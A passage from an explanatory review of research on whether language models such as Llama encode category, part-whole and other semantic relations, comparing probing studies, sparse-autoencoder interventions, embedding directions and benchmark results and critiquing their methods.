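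To test transitivity, Cao and colleagues trained the probe only on direct links and then tested it on pairs two to nine links apart. After the subtraction, Llama's F1 score stayed above 0.10 for pairs up to six links apart, then declined and fell below zero at nine. Across all distances, Llama averaged 0.15 for hypernymy and 0.12 for hyponymy, while FastText and LLaDA averaged below zero for both.

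The researchers suggest that two words appear in less similar contexts as the distance between them grows. People write about gyms and buildings in similar ways, but a sentence about objects in general may have nothing in common with a sentence about gyms. This would explain the decline, but it also suggests that the probe relies partly on how closely two words are related, since a probe that detected only "is a kind of" should accept "gym, object" as readily as "gym, building".

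### The word or its context

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the probe relied on the word itself or on the sentence around it. To remove the word, they masked it or, for Llama, used the activation at the token before it. To remove the context, they changed the model's attention so that each token received information only from itself, or equally from all the tokens available to it.

For hypernymy in Llama, removing the word lowered the F1 score by 0.17 on average, and removing the context lowered it by 0.06. In the direction test, the score fell by 0.17 without the word and by 0.02 without the context. ModernBERT and LLaDA depended somewhat more on context when they identified direct links. One passage of the paper states the reverse, but its tables and conclusion agree on these results. In the transitivity test, removing the context raised Llama's score for hypernymy by 0.07.

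The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because the token before a word in Llama reflects only the text to the left of that word, while a masked word in the other two models reflects the text on both sides. But Llama's dependence on the word makes it more plausible that the probe partly recognised typical category words such as "animal" and "object". A baseline that receives only the second word could have measured this, but the study doesn't include one.

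### Both words in one prompt

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, got much higher scores from the same Llama model. They took 1,000 pairs each for hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy from WordNet, and added 1,000 random pairs. They put each pair into short prompts such as "The word dog relates to animal" and averaged the activations of all the tokens in the prompt. A linear classifier then sorted the averages into five classes. As in the other study, the training and test pairs shared no words.

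Accuracy in the best layer for each relation was 0.75 for hypernymy, 0.84 for hyponymy, 0.74 for synonymy, 0.98 for antonymy and 0.93 for random pairs, compared with 0.20 for guessing. The middle layers generally carried most of the information, though it was uncertain which layer was best. Two smaller models, GPT-2 and Pythia 70M, did worse on every relation.

Antonymy may have been easy to identify partly because of grammar. About 11% of the words were adjectives, and WordNet doesn't arrange adjectives into categories, so a prompt with two adjectives couldn't be an example of hypernymy or hyponymy. The classifier could rule out both relations from part of speech alone.

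To test direction, Diera and Scherp swapped the words in each prompt, along with the expected label. On these separate test sets, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernymy and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponymy, while random pairs stayed at 0.91. The classifier uses averaged vectors, and an average of static word vectors is the same in either order, so it can only detect the order because Llama processed the second word with the first as context.

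Diera and Scherp conclude that models encode hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. However, swapping the words turns a hyponymy pair into a hypernymy pair, so the 0.65 is the share of swapped pairs for which the classifier correctly answered "hypernymy". A classifier that favoured "hyponymy" would produce the same gap even if the model encoded both directions equally well.

### Interventions on the probe

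Diera and Scherp also looked for sparse autoencoder features that encode each relation. They trained a linear probe on the features and picked the 256 with the largest weights, out of 32,768. They then added a relation's features to the activations for random pairs to test whether the features are enough to produce the relation, and set them to zero in true pairs to test whether the relation depends on them.

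| Relation (Llama 3.1 8B) | Pairs that switched to the relation after adding its features | Pairs that lost the relation after removing its features |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% |
| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% |
| Synonymy | 66% | 24% |
| Antonymy | 79% | 62% |

"Switched" and "lost" refer to the probe's output. Diera and Scherp didn't measure whether the model's next word changed, and they limit their claims accordingly. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the features, so changing those with the largest weights will affect it. Changing random features had less than a tenth of the effect, but random features usually have smaller weights.

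The experiment does give some information about how concentrated the relations are. In GPT-2, removing a similar number of features had little effect, so the probe's evidence there must be spread more widely. Diera and Scherp also infer that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, because removing hypernymy's features weakened the probe's preference for it much less than the equivalent removal did for hyponymy. But the probe lost similar shares of pairs for the two relations, and it can only lose pairs that it first got right. By a rough estimate from the main experiment's accuracies, it lost about half of those pairs in both cases.

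### Why the scores differ

The two studies measured different things, even though they used the same model and took their relations from the same database.

| | Cao and colleagues | Diera and Scherp |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the words | Different sentences | Same prompt |
| Input to the probe | Two separate activations | One average over the prompt |
| Layer | Last | Best for each relation |
| Classes | Seven, of very unequal size | Five, of equal size |
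| Score | F1, minus the random-vector score | Accuracy |
| Hypernymy | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The subtraction alone accounts for about half the gap, since the F1 score for hypernymy was 0.49 before the subtraction. False alarms also lower F1, but they don't affect the accuracy for a single relation. Suppose 28% of pairs are hypernymy pairs, as in Cao and colleagues' full data, and a probe labels 75% of them correctly but also labels 20% of the other pairs as hypernymy. Its accuracy on hypernymy is 0.75, but only 59% of the pairs it labels as hypernymy are correct, so its F1 score is 0.66.

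The most important difference is probably the prompt. When both words are in one sentence, Llama can relate them as it processes the text and the probe only has to read the result, whereas words from separate sentences leave the probe to work out the relation from two activations computed separately. Cao and colleagues excluded pairs from the same sentence to prevent shortcuts, but this also excluded any comparison the model itself makes.

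The higher scores are therefore evidence that Llama computes something about how two words are related when they appear together. This is compatible with the lower scores, which are evidence that the activations of single words aren't neatly arranged by relation. It is unclear how much the scores depend on the wording. With a new sentence frame, Diera and Scherp's average accuracy across relations and layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although accuracy in the best layers remained high.

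Their study can't separate taxonomic from part-whole relations, because it includes no part-whole pairs. A probe that detects any step from something smaller to something more inclusive would do as well on their hypernymy pairs as one that detects only "is a kind of".

### Looking for a part-whole direction

If a model had a single direction for "is part of", the step from "car" to "wheel" would be roughly parallel to the step from "bird" to "wing". Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested this on the input embeddings and unembeddings of two versions of Llama 2 7B. They took 1,742 pairs of parts and wholes from a database of everyday knowledge and from properties listed by volunteers. After whitening the vectors, as in the work of Park and colleagues, they estimated the direction as

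d = average of g(part) − g(whole),

where g is a word's whitened vector. They left each pair out of the average before testing it, then measured how far its own difference extended along d.

For random pairs, the results averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41. For true pairs, the average was between 8 and 11 depending on the set of vectors, but about 30% of the pairs were below zero, and only 10 to 14% were above the highest random pair. So a minority of true pairs fit the direction well, and many don't fit it at all.

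Proietti and Lenci then estimated a separate direction for each of four kinds of thing. The table shows how strongly the pairs in each row align with each direction in the chat version's unembeddings.

| Pairs | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
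| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

The directions hardly transfer from one class to another. Only mammals and birds, which share many parts, show some overlap. Proietti and Lenci conclude that the models encode class-specific "part of" relations rather than a general one.

The evidence against a general direction is fairly good, but the evidence for class-specific directions is weaker because the same words recur within each class. The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles, so many of the differences subtract the same vector. We can estimate the effect of this repetition by assuming that the word vectors have no structure and are all perpendicular.

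Whitened vectors in this model have an average squared length of 4,096. With 51 different parts and seven vehicles, the average difference has a squared length of about 4,096 × (1/51 + 1/7) ≈ 666, and a length of about 26. Each pair has the same vehicle as about six of the other 50 pairs, so the inner product of its difference with the average difference is about 4,096 × 6.3/50 ≈ 516. Dividing by 26 gives an alignment of about 20, even without a learned relation.

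Repetition could therefore produce much of the 33 for vehicles. For birds, where 17 species appear in 51 pairs, the same calculation gives only about 9, far below the reported 44, though parts such as beaks and wings probably recur too. The remaining alignment also needn't involve a relation. A direction from vehicles to vehicle parts could just separate two groups of words, one typical of cars and trucks and the other of wheels and engines.

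The lack of transfer resembles Sakata and colleagues' result for categories, where maps fitted to one domain were poor at steering another. In that study, the relation changed along with the domain. Proietti and Lenci kept the relation the same and varied only the class of thing, so their result is clearer evidence that subject matter affects these directions. But they studied only the fixed vectors at the model's input and output, so a general part-whole direction could still exist in the layers between.

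### Parts mistaken for kinds

Models also confuse the two hierarchies in their answers. When Proietti and Lenci asked GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 to list the parts of a temple, the lists included particular temples, such as Luxor. Such mistakes were rare, and about 97% of the parts in a sample of GPT-4's lists were correct. But GPT-4 did worse when it had to accept, for example, that a wheel is part of a car and also deny that a car is part of a wheel. It judged both directions correctly for at most 69% of the pairs from the database of everyday knowledge.

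*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) reports a more recent test of 17 models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. The test uses dictionary definitions (glosses) instead of words to avoid ambiguity. For example, "day" is the opposite of "night" in one sense, but in another it is a whole that includes the night. The test also excludes definitions that contain the word they define, so that a model can't rely on how often two words occur together.

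The test has 3,069 pairs of senses, with definitions in five languages. For each pair, a model had to choose among hypernymy, hyponymy, holonymy, meronymy and antonymy, first in one order and then in the other. It got credit for a pair only if it was right both times.

No model had an average F1 score above 0.5. These are the scores of the two GPT-5.6 models without solved examples, compared with a small classifier trained on vectors for the definitions:

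| | Antonymy | Hypernymy | Holonymy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Trained classifier | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The best models were fairly good at hypernymy, but all 17 did badly on holonymy. In 27% of holonymy cases, a model's two answers were consistent with each other but wrong. On average, 59% of these wrong answers were "hypernymy" and only 15% were "hyponymy". The models therefore tended to get the direction of the hierarchy right but mistake a whole for a broader category.

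Models made a different error on hypernymy. In 39% of cases, a model was right for only one order of the two terms, and in about two thirds of these it gave the same label for both orders, as if "is a kind of" worked in both directions. These averages include many small models, so they are poor evidence of how the strongest ones perform.

The test measures behaviour, so it can't show how the models represent the relations. A model might encode parts and kinds separately but fail to connect them with the labels in the question. However, replacing terms such as "meronym" with plain descriptions made no significant difference in preliminary experiments. The trained classifier's 0.31 for holonymy shows that the definitions contain usable information. The models also had to answer with a single digit and no intermediate reasoning, so the test may understate what they could work out.

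### Maps that extract the same kind of answer

Another way to compare relations is to compare their maps from one concept to another. If "is a kind of" were a single operation, a map fitted to one set of category pairs should work on another set. Christ and colleagues found groups of interchangeable maps among their 79 relations. Some groups shared a type of answer, such as a country or a year. The groups were similar in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX 20B.

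Some relations did not group by broad property as Christ and colleagues had expected. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and the other for names of people such as actors and athletes, so even gender isn't a single property that one map can extract from any subject. Relations about age, including the one that pairs "sheep" with "lamb" and the one that pairs an occupation with the age people associate with it, didn't form a group.

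Other maps worked on each other's subjects for reasons largely unrelated to meaning. A map that finds the first letter of a word also did well at finding superlatives, probably because "tall" and "tallest" often begin with the same token. In another group, the subject's name already contained the answer, as with a theorem named after a mathematician. Christ and colleagues had placed the taxonomic relation "species belonging to a genus" in this group. The first word of a species' Latin name is its genus, so a map can answer by copying that word.

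The maps also contain much less information than their size suggests. Storing the 47 maps from Hernandez and colleagues' relations separately takes about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a network of fewer than a million numbers that receives a vector for a relation and produces its map. The network predicted the answers better than the separate maps did. Much of this advantage probably came from fitting the training examples, because on new subjects from the 79 relations the network scored 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer.

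They then tested whether the network could produce maps for relations it hadn't seen. It succeeded only when the training set included a nearly interchangeable relation. But with arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6", it was right 96% of the time on new ones. The network can therefore learn a general rule for producing maps when the relations are regular enough, but it didn't learn one for relations between everyday concepts.

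The 79 relations include "object superclass", which links an object to its category, and one that links a fruit to its outside colour. Christ and colleagues tested each relation's map on the other's subjects but don't discuss the result, which would be hard to interpret in any case. A better test would check whether category maps work on one another's subjects more often than on the subjects of property relations. However, "object superclass" is the only relation in the set that links everyday things to their categories, so there is no second map to compare it with.

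### Categories against properties

No published study appears to have tested "is a kind of" against "has the property" directly in the same activations of a language model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) describes earlier research that comes close, in which the task was to tell hypernym pairs from pairs in one other relation at a time, including the relation between a thing and its attribute. Success would show only that the pairs are distinguishable, which is the weakest of the four senses of "separable", and a classifier can often distinguish them by recognising the type of the second word.

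Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, measured the relations "hyponym of", "feature of" and "part of" in the 384 attention heads of one model, InternLM2 1.8B. Their texts came from a collection of scientific abstracts with labelled relations between terms. They replaced each term with a capital letter so the model couldn't use what it already knew about the terms.

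For each labelled pair, the analysis selected attention heads that attended to the first letter at least 2.2 times as strongly as to any other token. It then measured how much each head's output favoured the second letter over the other tokens in the text so far. A head that scored well over many "hyponym of" pairs counted as encoding that relation.

Each relation involved about 5 to 15 heads. The heads for "hyponym of" were more clustered than those for some other relations, and different relations shared some heads. Ren and colleagues suggest that relations people define separately may not be separate in the model.

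The method can't settle whether the model distinguishes categories from features. Ren and colleagues removed the most frequent function words from the texts, which may have deleted phrases such as "is a" that show which relation holds. A head that only linked letters mentioned close together could then score well on all three relations. The researchers didn't disable any heads to test whether doing so impaired one relation more than another. Also, "feature of" in a scientific abstract is only loosely comparable to a dog being furry.

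Part-whole pairs are the best available substitute for property pairs, because having wings is both a part-whole fact and a property of robins. For properties of this kind, Cao and colleagues' probe compares part-whole relations (meronymy) with category relations (hypernymy) in the same activations, using pairs of nouns. A breakdown of how often it confused the two would be the closest thing to a direct answer, but it would not cover colours, sizes and abilities, which aren't parts.
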